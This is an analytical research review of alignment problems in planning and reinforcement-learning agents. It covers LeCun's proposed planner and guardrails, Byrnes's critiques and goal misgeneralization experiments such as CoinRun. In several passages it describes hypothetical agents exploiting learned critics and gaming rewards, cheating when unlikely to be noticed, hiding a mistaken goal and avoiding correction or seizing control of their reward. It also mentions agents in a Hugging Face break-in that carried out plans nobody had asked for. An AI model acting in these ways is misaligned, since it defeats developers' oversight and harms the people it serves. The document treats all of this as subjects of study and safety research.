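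A planner might not need luck to find the flaw. LeCun (2022) specifies in colloquium slides that all the cost modules are differentiable, which lets the planner calculate how to change a plan to reduce its cost. Researchers use essentially the same calculation to alter a picture until an image classifier mislabels it.

Such flaws can survive extensive training. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level by combining search with a learned critic. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It didn't play well by ordinary standards, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. A separate program searched for this weakness, whereas a planner with a flawed critic would itself be searching for its critic's errors.

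Carrying out a bad plan would usually correct the critic, except in the irreversible and avoided cases discussed earlier. Developers could also penalize plans unlike anything the agent has experienced. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but thinks the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning and inventing new things, which is much of the reason for building it.

### LeCun's case for steerable agents

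LeCun expects agents of this kind to be controllable. A chat model's good behavior is a tendency that comes from training, and an unusual prompt can sometimes get around it. A planner would check every plan against its objective before acting. Developers could add a guardrail, a function g that is positive when a predicted state breaks a rule and zero otherwise, and have the planner minimize

task cost + λ · g,

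where λ sets how much a violation matters. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints among the things that the intrinsic cost could measure. To give the agent a new task, a developer would change the task cost and leave the world model and guardrails alone. No user could talk the agent out of a guardrail, because a conversation wouldn't change the code. LeCun also rejects the idea that intelligence by itself creates a desire to dominate.

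Despite these advantages, guardrails of this form have limits. If a violation adds a penalty of 10 but reduces the task penalty by 12, the agent will commit it. A stricter design would reject every plan for which g is positive, so that no benefit could outweigh the rule. The rule would still fail if the world model didn't predict the violation or if g didn't detect it. Building a reliable detector is fairly easy for a rule like "never enter the flower bed", but not for "never deceive anyone".

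### Byrnes's reply

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone works out what the intrinsic cost should contain. He objects first to the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. If a robot dislikes a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply, by persuasion or otherwise. Many goals give an agent similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

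He thinks removing these three terms wouldn't be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to acquire resources. He also doesn't think treating the agent well would solve the problem. Kindness works on most people because they have social motives as well as selfish ones. Someone without social motives might cooperate only as long as it benefited them.

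LeCun's proposal includes social motives but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagines people watching video from the robot's cameras and rating each frame on things like whether someone is praising the robot and whether the people nearby are happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

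An agent could get excellent scores from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, so that they keep thanking it for more. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures get high scores from the network, and watch them all day. Byrnes doesn't claim either outcome is certain, but he argues that two learned components, the frozen network and the critic, would both have to judge situations unlike anything in their training, while the planner searched for cases they got wrong.

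This is a strong objection to one way of filling in LeCun's proposal, but it doesn't show that every way would fail. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. His reason is that human brains can produce kindness, though he considers this inconclusive because kindness might also require growing up in a human body among other people. His broader complaint is that researchers may learn to build capable planners before they know what to put in the intrinsic cost, in which case someone could build the dangerous version first.

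### Answers to the reply

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce some errors, but pointed out that people would then have to label vectors they can't read. The meaning of those vectors would also change as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed frozen. A pattern that meant "a person is in pain" when the developers wrote the intrinsic cost might later mean something else.

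Another participant suggested making the world model learn very slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, so that the cost function and people's understanding of the agent could keep up with it. This would deal with the problem by giving up most of the agent's ability to learn after release.

The same participant developed other ideas in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. One is an "altruism controller", a module that records how much the agent's social and self-interested drives normally contribute to its plans. A robot might reasonably move its arm in whatever way saves energy, but its plan for the whole day should depend mostly on people's welfare. The controller would make the agent reconsider any unusually selfish plan.

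The controller could catch a robot that spent the day guarding its charger. It probably wouldn't catch the one with the heroin, because that plan scores best on the social terms. The post also proposes adding critics to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't know what code to write for this even if only one person's opinion of good reasoning counted. The post offers no guarantee, and its author expects the approach to require an enormous amount of new science.

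### Can a developer inspect the objective?

Nobody can point to the part of a chat model that contains its preferences. In a planner, a developer knows which component predicts and which evaluates, and can record why the planner chose a plan. A log might show that the robot crossed the flower bed because that saved 15 seconds and no guardrail applied. Testers could also give the critic descriptions of the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, in whatever form it accepts, and read its scores without relying on the agent's answers. Byrnes thinks separating the components matters for this reason, even if the numbers inside each one are unreadable.

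One skeptic of this view warned that the labels could mislead, because the actor and the critic may each learn a simplified world model, information about values may leak into the main world model, and the actor may not have learned to do what the critic rates highly. For example, Dreamer's actor doesn't use the reward function when it acts, so a correct reward function doesn't prove that the actor has learned the right habits. LeCun's design has the same weakness wherever the agent relies on habits copied from earlier plans.

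The intrinsic cost would probably be the easiest part to read, especially if it were ordinary code. But the agent depends on the critic, a trained network, for anything beyond the planner's short horizon. Byrnes doubts that researchers could read such a system fully. It might contain millions of learned concepts, some as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts, and they would keep changing. A company that repeatedly stopped its agent to examine it could also lose to one that didn't. Still, he notes that researchers who could read the critic well enough could check the agent's motives directly, even if the intrinsic cost was flawed.

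### World-model companies in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). It then had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In July LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

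The technical evidence is at an early stage. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described preprints from LeCun's circle in late May as showing that current models remain brittle. In September, AMI's head of world models called its work a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Marble, a product from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, generates environments people can explore. A program can generate an environment without having a goal within it, so we can learn little from products like this about what a planning agent would pursue.

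No company is publicly known to have built an agent with LeCun's full design, including the intrinsic cost. Future agents of this kind may not be separate from language models. In December 2025, LeCun and several researchers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion weights that works with both images and language.

### Planners that contain a language model

A language model could do at least three jobs in a planning agent, and the lessons from chat models would apply differently to each.

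If a language model serves as the world model, its predictions can be sentences, so people could read what the agent expects to happen, and part of the fourth lesson, about visible deliberation, would apply again. Human characters would still appear only as people the agent expected to meet, and the agent's goal would come from the cost function. But a planner that relied on forecasts as biased as Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin flips would underestimate the risk of outcomes the Assistant dislikes, so a base model might be a better choice.

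If the language model proposes plans and the planner chooses among them, human text has much more influence on what the agent does. Choosing the best of n independent proposals makes any particular plan at most n times as likely. If a chat model would propose a treacherous plan once in a billion attempts, choosing among 10,000 proposals raises the chance to at most one in 100,000. The first three lessons would largely apply again, because the plans would come from a character that narrow training could corrupt and that researchers could study. The altruism controller's author made a similar proposal later in 2023, which was to train LeCun's kind of agent on the outputs of a language model that plays an "exemplary actor".

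This protection weakens if developers repeatedly train the language model on the chosen plans. LeCun's slides include a similar step, which trains the agent's habits on the planner's best actions. Each round of choosing among n plans can multiply a plan's probability by up to n, so with 10,000 plans per round, the limit no longer rules out even a one-in-a-billion plan after two or three rounds.

The language model could also act as the judge that scores predicted futures. An objective could then use concepts such as consent and cruelty without anyone having to define them in code, and the lessons about character would apply to the judge. For example, researchers could look for persona vectors in it, and narrow fine-tuning might make it approve of cruelty. But giving the judge a good character would not give the planner one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that learned judges work for chat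 models because training optimizes only weakly against them. Under stronger optimization, a chat model typically ends up writing gibberish that scores well. A strong planner might instead carry out a competent plan for something bizarre. The judge's ratings also can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing harm from one that avoids being caught.

A more capable judge would be harder to fool, particularly if it could read the planner's forecasts. Byrnes doubts it would stay reliable, because an agent that keeps inventing new concepts and technologies would soon propose plans the judge lacked the background to assess. If the judge learned alongside the agent, its values might change too.

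Byrnes makes a more general argument about hybrids in the discussion of his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they had created new sciences. The models would have needed some way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have had to judge ideas by their results, and that the influence of human text would have faded over the centuries.

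One reader objected that people also judge ideas partly by results and still keep their social instincts, so a model that imitated people well enough might keep something like those instincts while it made discoveries. Byrnes answered that today's models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that carries over to a new subject. His answer is about what today's models can do, so it leaves open whether a later model that gained this ability would keep its human-like motives.

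## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch pursue?

Many existing agents started from random weights and never learned from human text, so they are the closest available test of the claim that chat models get their human-like goals from text. If that claim is right, these agents should lack such goals. Their goals should depend on the reward, the training environment and the network's own tendencies. AlphaZero and MuZero are the best-known examples, but researchers have learned more about goals from much smaller agents that play simple video games.

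### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was what the researchers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

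The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This was the first published demonstration of goal misgeneralization in an agent of this kind. The agent's behavior differs from specification gaming, as when the Tetris program paused the game to avoid losing, because the reward had no loophole and the agent scored badly on it.

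An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in the coin.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere.

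That result is encouraging, but the results from a second game were less so. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Other agents, trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, also relied on location unless the region was quite large. In both games, the researchers knew which coincidence they had to remove from the training. The developer of a general agent would have to guess which of many coincidences in its training mattered.

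*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to make better use of rare informative levels. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. The alternative uses regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best achievable reward in θ − reward of π in θ,

and tries to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1% of its average reward, and training may stop before correcting so small a loss. Its regret in that one level, however, is the full 10 points.

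The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the maximum average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The method also needs at least one level where the two goals lead to different behavior. If the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that runs to the end has no regret on any of them.

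### What decides between goals that earn the same reward?

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent earns full reward whether its goal is to get the coin, go right or reach the wall. To distinguish the last two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so it was apparently going right rather than seeking the wall.

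The agent's critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had trained together on the same reward and shared most of their network, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin. A developer who used the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have expected it to stop at the wall.

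Two further experiments suggest which substitutes are likely. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by color instead of shape. In the other, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a step toward the reward, and the agent could do it more often than it could open chests.

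When several goals earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one is learned, as with nice and treacherous assistants. In a chat model, that depends largely on human text, but in these agents it depends on the network and the learning method, which make some goals easier to learn than others. Architecture could therefore matter more to these agents' goals than to a chat model's. An agent whose network learned shapes more easily than colors might have gone to the red line.

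Nobody seems to have trained a transformer in place of the convolutional network to check whether it also runs past the coin. The experiment would need little compute, since each original training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Whether such a simple agent has a goal at all is a fair question. Langosco and colleagues answer it by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes:

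p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over fixed rules d that turn each observation into an action. In both, η is how plausible the goal or rule was beforehand. If the first sum is larger and the agent earns little reward, the paper calls this goal misgeneralization.

They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. A path that headed for the goal's old location was roughly 8 million times as probable under the first explanation. A path that wandered after a change of starting point fitted the second slightly better. The calculation is impractical in an environment as complicated as CoinRun, so the case for a goal there rests on the agent's consistent behavior. That consistency is enough to meet this report's definition of goal content, but the goal may be little more than a strong habit of moving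 right.

### Finding goals and plans inside the network

In 2023 Mini and colleagues studied a simulated mouse that had been trained in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found 11 channels in its network that tracked the cheese's location, and by editing these they could partly control where the mouse went. So the mouse had at least two goals, rather than a single wrong goal that had replaced the right one, and the situation affected which one it pursued.

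Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. The agent had no built-in search and no separate world model. Even so, the researchers could predict which way it would later push a box from a given square by fitting simple formulas to its activations. The agent formed these plans before acting and improved those that had problems. When the researchers edited a plan inside the network, the agent tended to follow the edited version.

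These studies suggest that the third lesson from chat models, that researchers can read and steer what is inside a network, doesn't depend entirely on human text. But the features they found are far simpler than persona vectors, and the researchers knew what to look for, since a developer can guess that a Sokoban agent represents boxes. The Sokoban agent also shows that planning can develop without a separate objective that people can inspect, like the one in LeCun's design.

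*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how learning one goal affects the next. In a deliberately simple setting, agents learn to pursue one object and then another. The aim is to predict from an agent's training history what it will do in unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent trained to pursue coins and then gems might pursue only gems, or it might return to coins when no gem is in sight. Chat models also go through several stages of training, but every stage after pretraining acts on a network that has already learned from people, so the effect of the stages is hard to isolate.

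### Human concepts without human values

An agent can come to share concepts with people without learning from them. McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero, which had seen no human games, represented ideas that chess players use, such as the balance of material or the safety of the king. They fitted simple formulas to its network's activations at different points in training and could recover many of these concepts. The concepts were absent from the random starting network and became easier to recover as AlphaZero improved.

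AlphaZero also learned things that people hadn't. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that were typical of its games but not of human ones, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. They turned these into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players did better on new puzzles that used the same concepts. Four players are too few to show much about the size of the improvement, but the grandmasters evidently learned at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

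Agents trained from scratch may share our concepts without coming to share our values. AlphaZero and people share some chess concepts because any player, human or program, who can't tell when a king is in danger will lose. Winning doesn't depend on human values in the same way. A person playing against a nervous child might let the child win, but AlphaZero never would, because its training rewarded only the result.

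An AlphaZero trained to get itself checkmated would have nearly the same concepts as the original but the opposite goal. To lose reliably against an opponent also trained to lose, it would have to represent king safety, threats and traps about as well as the original does.

An agent that had to deal with people would probably form concepts like trust and anger. These concepts would make its thinking easier for us to follow, but they wouldn't make the agent trustworthy.

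### Why "zero" language models don't count

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to solve mathematics and programming problems by RL. Its name recalls AlphaZero, but its RL began with the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, rather than with random weights. The "Zero" means only that DeepSeek didn't train it on worked examples of reasoning between pretraining and RL.

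The mostly benign reasoning that Clymer and his coauthors saw in R1-Zero therefore supports the view that human text can continue to influence a model throughout RL training. It can't show what RL alone would produce, because an agent trained from scratch would start without knowing what a mathematics problem was or how to reason about one in a mixture of English and Chinese.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, also does not meet the standard. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Human proofs were only about 0.1% of the total. As with the bits added by post-training, that share is a poor measure of influence, because the first proofs determine which ones the program can find next.

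### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, argue that learning from human data can't take AI much beyond what people already know. An agent trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and it would have had to test ideas against the world to find better explanations. They expect future agents to learn mostly from streams of their own experience lasting months or years.

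Silver and Sutton's agents would also get a different kind of reward, one "grounded" in the environment. They point out that when a person rates an answer, the rating comes before anyone has seen the consequences, so the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of judging the recipe. Other possible signals include exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

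No single signal would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so they suggest a reward that adapts. A neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, while the agent worked to maximize the reward the network produced. In a simple version with 100 signals g, the agent maximizes

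r = w₁ · g₁ + w₂ · g₂ + … + w₁₀₀ · g₁₀₀,

and user feedback gradually changes the weights w.

Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit. If an agent began making far too many paperclips, people would show concern and the reward would change before any disaster. They compare this to how people set one another targets and revise them when someone games the system. They admit that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also say that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret.

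Their proposal allows for human text. They want to combine AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries with the breadth of language models, and they suggest that an agent might use a language model's computations when it plans. They don't say where the text would enter or whether it would affect the agent's aims or only its knowledge.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the reward proposal would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a machine that shakes it. An agent given five years to improve a user's Spanish could steal money in case it needed it later, or bribe the examiner. If users' satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent can gain by forcing them to report that they are satisfied.

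Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every possible combination of signals would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible. Feedback could then only replace one bad objective with another. He hasn't shown this for every combination, but given his examples, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a safe combination exists.

Whether developers can correct a faulty reward depends largely on how capable the agent is. Byrnes expects developers to fix faulty rewards through feedback for years, with impressive and profitable results, until an agent can plan how to avoid being corrected. In Silver and Sutton's paperclip example, developers can correct the agent in time only if it doesn't anticipate the correction.

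His deeper objection, which also appears in *Foom & Doom 2*, is to rewards that judge only outward behavior. He calls them "behaviorist". Suppose an agent gains 1 point from cheating if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. If q is the chance of being noticed, its average gain is

(1 − q) · 1 − q · 10,

which is positive whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that never cheats will therefore earn less than one that cheats only when it is unlikely to be noticed. Heavier penalties lower the threshold but don't remove it.

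Byrnes believes the human brain escapes this because its rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking. Someone can feel guilty about a theft while still only planning it. An AI equivalent would need a system that reads the agent's plans and feeds the result into its reward, and nobody knows how to build one. Even with such a system, an agent that loses reward for plans that look dishonest may learn to plan in a form the system doesn't recognize.

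### Could faulty rewards hold these agents back?

Silver had already discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast, where he said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the safety of such systems needed an enormous amount of research. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves try, in their essay, to work out what such AIs will do.

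A reader of the post raised a more technical objection. AlphaZero could become superhuman because nobody can fake a win at chess. In most other fields, an agent that exploits its reward will produce papers that only look good and programs that don't work. Developers might therefore have to solve specification gaming before RL could produce anything very powerful, and solving it would also be progress on alignment.

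Byrnes replied that people could avoid the problem by controlling the agent's reward with a button. They would tell the agent to earn $1 billion, and would press the button only after checking the bank account and waiting to see whether anything was wrong. He compared this to controlling someone with an addictive drug. The agent would do useful work without caring about anyone, until it could seize the button. The reader objected that so much human checking would slow the agent down and remove most of the value of automating the work.

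Whether the button would work depends on how well future agents can learn from rare, delayed rewards. Today's methods do this badly in complicated environments, which supports the reader's view for now. A better method would make Byrnes's argument much stronger, because it is easy to check whether an agent has earned money but hard to check whether it has good intentions.

### A company built on the idea

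Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and in September it hired six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sovereign AI, a British government investment body, has also invested. In June the company agreed to use Google Cloud's processors to train what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

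Ineffable Intelligence's plan is stricter than the one in Silver and Sutton's essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes a system that learns everything from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, so they are describing what it hopes to do. The company isn't publicly known to have released an agent. If it succeeds, it will have built the first general agent for which the text-anchoring claim gives no reason to expect a human-like starting point.

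### From game agents to general ones

Existing agents are consistent with the text-anchoring claim. None has shown anything like a human character, and their goals can be explained by their rewards, training levels and networks. But this is weak support, because the rival views predict the same thing. It would also be hard for these agents to show a human character. The CoinRun agent, for example, can only run and jump, so it can't be honest or cruel.

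The agents also have no one to be kind to. AlphaZero has an opponent, but chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so training could never favor helping the other player. A fairer test would put agents trained without human text in a world where they could benefit from cooperating repeatedly, then check whether they still helped one another when helping brought no reward. If they did, something like kindness could come from reward alone, but if they stopped, that would support Byrnes.

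These agents also don't know that they are being trained. An agent can't behave well to avoid being retrained unless it represents itself as something that people could retrain. CoinRun is therefore not direct evidence about deception, and the agent's failure was easy to see because the agent had no reason to hide it. A general agent with a mistaken goal might understand that revealing the goal would lead developers to change it.

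Continual learning is another difference that could make general agents safer. Researchers stopped training the CoinRun agent before they moved the coin. If it had kept learning, the missing reward would gradually have weakened its habit of going right. Byrnes expects continual learning to correct most errors of this kind in the same way.

Critics of arguments like Byrnes's complain that anyone can say "future algorithms will be different" to avoid learning from present ones. They have a point, since small agents have so far shown odd and narrow goals rather than ruthless ones. But it seems likely that a correct reward won't guarantee the intended goal in future agents either, because the same reasoning applies to any agent whose training rewards two goals equally. That reasoning doesn't show which goal a general agent would end up with.

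## Can research on language models be applied to a different kind of AI?

Most alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, study language models. If the first AI able to overpower people is a different kind of system, their work could still help in three ways. Their findings about language models' goals might hold for the new system, their methods for identifying those goals might work on it, and well-behaved language models might help people build it.

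One of these can carry over without the others. A thermometer made for people also works on a dog, although a healthy dog's temperature would count as a fever in a person.

### The case that current AIs tell us almost nothing

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that people use "AI" to mean both whatever present training methods produce and the very different kind of system people fear. The feared kind would plan and model the world as humans do, but with more processing power and different values. The only known planners of this kind are people and some human organizations, and people deceive one another and fight over small differences in values.

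Many arguments that chat models are safe assume that the models contain no hidden planner scheming against their users. Ruthenis accepted this assumption but concluded that chat models aren't general intelligences. Ruthenis argued that the ability they lack is also needed to found new sciences, so developers could make them a thousand times larger without creating either a catastrophe or a scientific revolution. Giving them that ability would also remove what keeps them safe. On this view, studying chat models would teach us little about how to align AGI.

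Ruthenis worried most that a developer with good evidence that chat models are safe would make a seemingly small change to the design and not notice that the evidence no longer applies. The warning is useful even to people who reject the rest of the argument. For example, if a developer lets a chat model's weights change after release, the system is still a chat model, but the tests run before release no longer cover it.

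The argument is weakest in assuming a sharp break between systems that can plan in this way and systems that can't. If the ability grows gradually, each generation provides some evidence about the next. Ruthenis gave little reason to expect a break, and put the burden of proof on those who think language models could become AGI. But predicting that AGI will scheme because people do is also an inference from one kind of system to another. One reader pointed out that people also tend to care about others and haven't destroyed the world, so the same comparison could support the opposite prediction. To choose between the two predictions, we would need to know whether the mechanisms that produce these behaviors in people would also exist in the AI.

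Another reader described an agent that could do all human research but could plan only in written words, because a single pass through its network was too weak to plan without them. It would be as capable as the systems Ruthenis feared, yet people could still read its plans. The reader thought this unlikely but put the chance at about 15%.

A later reviewer objected that a network that predicts agents' decisions might become an agent itself. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this objection, since the agents responsible made and carried out plans nobody had asked for. The reviewer still agreed that the good behavior of existing models is little reassurance, because the theories that predict catastrophe from advanced AI also predict that today's models would behave roughly this way.

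Ruthenis conceded in the discussion that the title might be too strong. In a September 2025 comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform or destroy the world, but was surer than ever that they wouldn't become AGI.

### How much confidence survives a break?

One reader asked Ruthenis to imagine that people feared an alien invasion, captured an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee, and made it as helpful and harmless as a chat model. The reader thought that would surely be encouraging. Ruthenis replied with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced neighbor. The tribe can't tell from the puppy's loyalty whether the neighbor plans to wipe them out for their resources.

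The good behavior of chat models is evidence about how a new kind of AI would behave only to the extent that the new AI would share the cause of that behavior.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that good behavior in past generations justifies 90% confidence that the next system will behave well if it shares the relevant cause, and 50% if it doesn't. If s is the chance that it shares the cause, then

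confidence = s · 0.9 + (1 − s) · 0.5.

When s is 60%, this gives 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74% |
| Past behavior justifies 100% confidence, not 90%, if the cause is shared | 80% |
| The chance of sharing the cause is 80%, not 60% | 82% |
| Confidence without the shared cause is 10%, not 50% | 58% |

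In this example, more good behavior from existing models can't raise confidence above 80% unless it also shows what causes the behavior. Research into the cause could do more. If the text-anchoring claim is right, s would be high for a looped transformer trained on the usual text and close to zero for an agent trained from scratch.

The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) was surprised by how capable Claude Code had become while remaining friendly, and wondered how much less to worry. Byrnes expects the dangerous systems to be qualitatively different, which makes s low. He also expects AI without human-like social motives to be ruthless by default, so he would replace the 50% with a much lower figure too.

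The sixth lesson from chat models was that weaker models show what problems to expect in stronger ones. Findings from weak chat models, good or bad, are a less reliable guide to a new design than to a larger chat model. Emergent misalignment, for instance, may depend on learning from text that associates cheating with malice, so a system trained on other data might not develop it. Still, checking a new system for a problem it doesn't have only wastes some effort, while assuming that it lacks a problem it does have could be disastrous. Developers should therefore check any new system for the problems found in chat models, and should not assume it is free of a problem just because chat models are.

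A weak version of the new design would give better early warning than a powerful chat model, because it would share more of the causes that shape the new AI's goals. This works only if developers have time to study weak versions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. One of his reasons is that progress has been extremely smooth, which would no longer be true after a sharp break.

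Even without a new architecture, findings about today's language models might not hold for much more capable ones. In a June 2026 podcast interview that Tom Reed summarizes, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, said that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he thinks we lack compelling evidence that they would still work as AI goes from human-level to superintelligent.

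### How soon could a new design arrive?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects a change much bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. One objection is that someone would already have found a much better approach, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, but he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea even in a large market, though both ideas were far easier to try than a new kind of AI.

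Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addressed people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far off. He used the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. One formula that produces his estimates is

P(new paradigm within t years) = t / (a + t),

where a is the number of years since the last advance of similar size. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years.

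*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the problem of how to define the thing whose age we are measuring. Alexander also lists chain of thought, from 2024, as a landmark. If AGI needs only a change of that size, the same formula gives even odds of such a change within two years. The estimate therefore depends on how large a change AGI requires, which people disagree about.

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 forum post, describes the wait for a theoretical breakthrough as memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting has no effect on how much longer it will take. If we keep Alexander's median of nine years but make the wait memoryless, the chance within three years is 21% instead of 25%, so the choice of formula makes little difference over such a short period. The post estimates, based on what it calls "vibes", that the breakthrough will probably take less than ten years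 and may already have happened.

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks the next paradigm would spread faster because companies already have the computing power. He also expects them to switch only when scaling language models stops working. Progress would then continue from wherever language models left off. The first large system of the new kind could therefore be about as capable as the best language models, leaving researchers few weaker versions to study beforehand for early warning signs.

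Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would have much in common with today's systems. He imagines a family tree of AI methods and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and language models would have. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, and the critic Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

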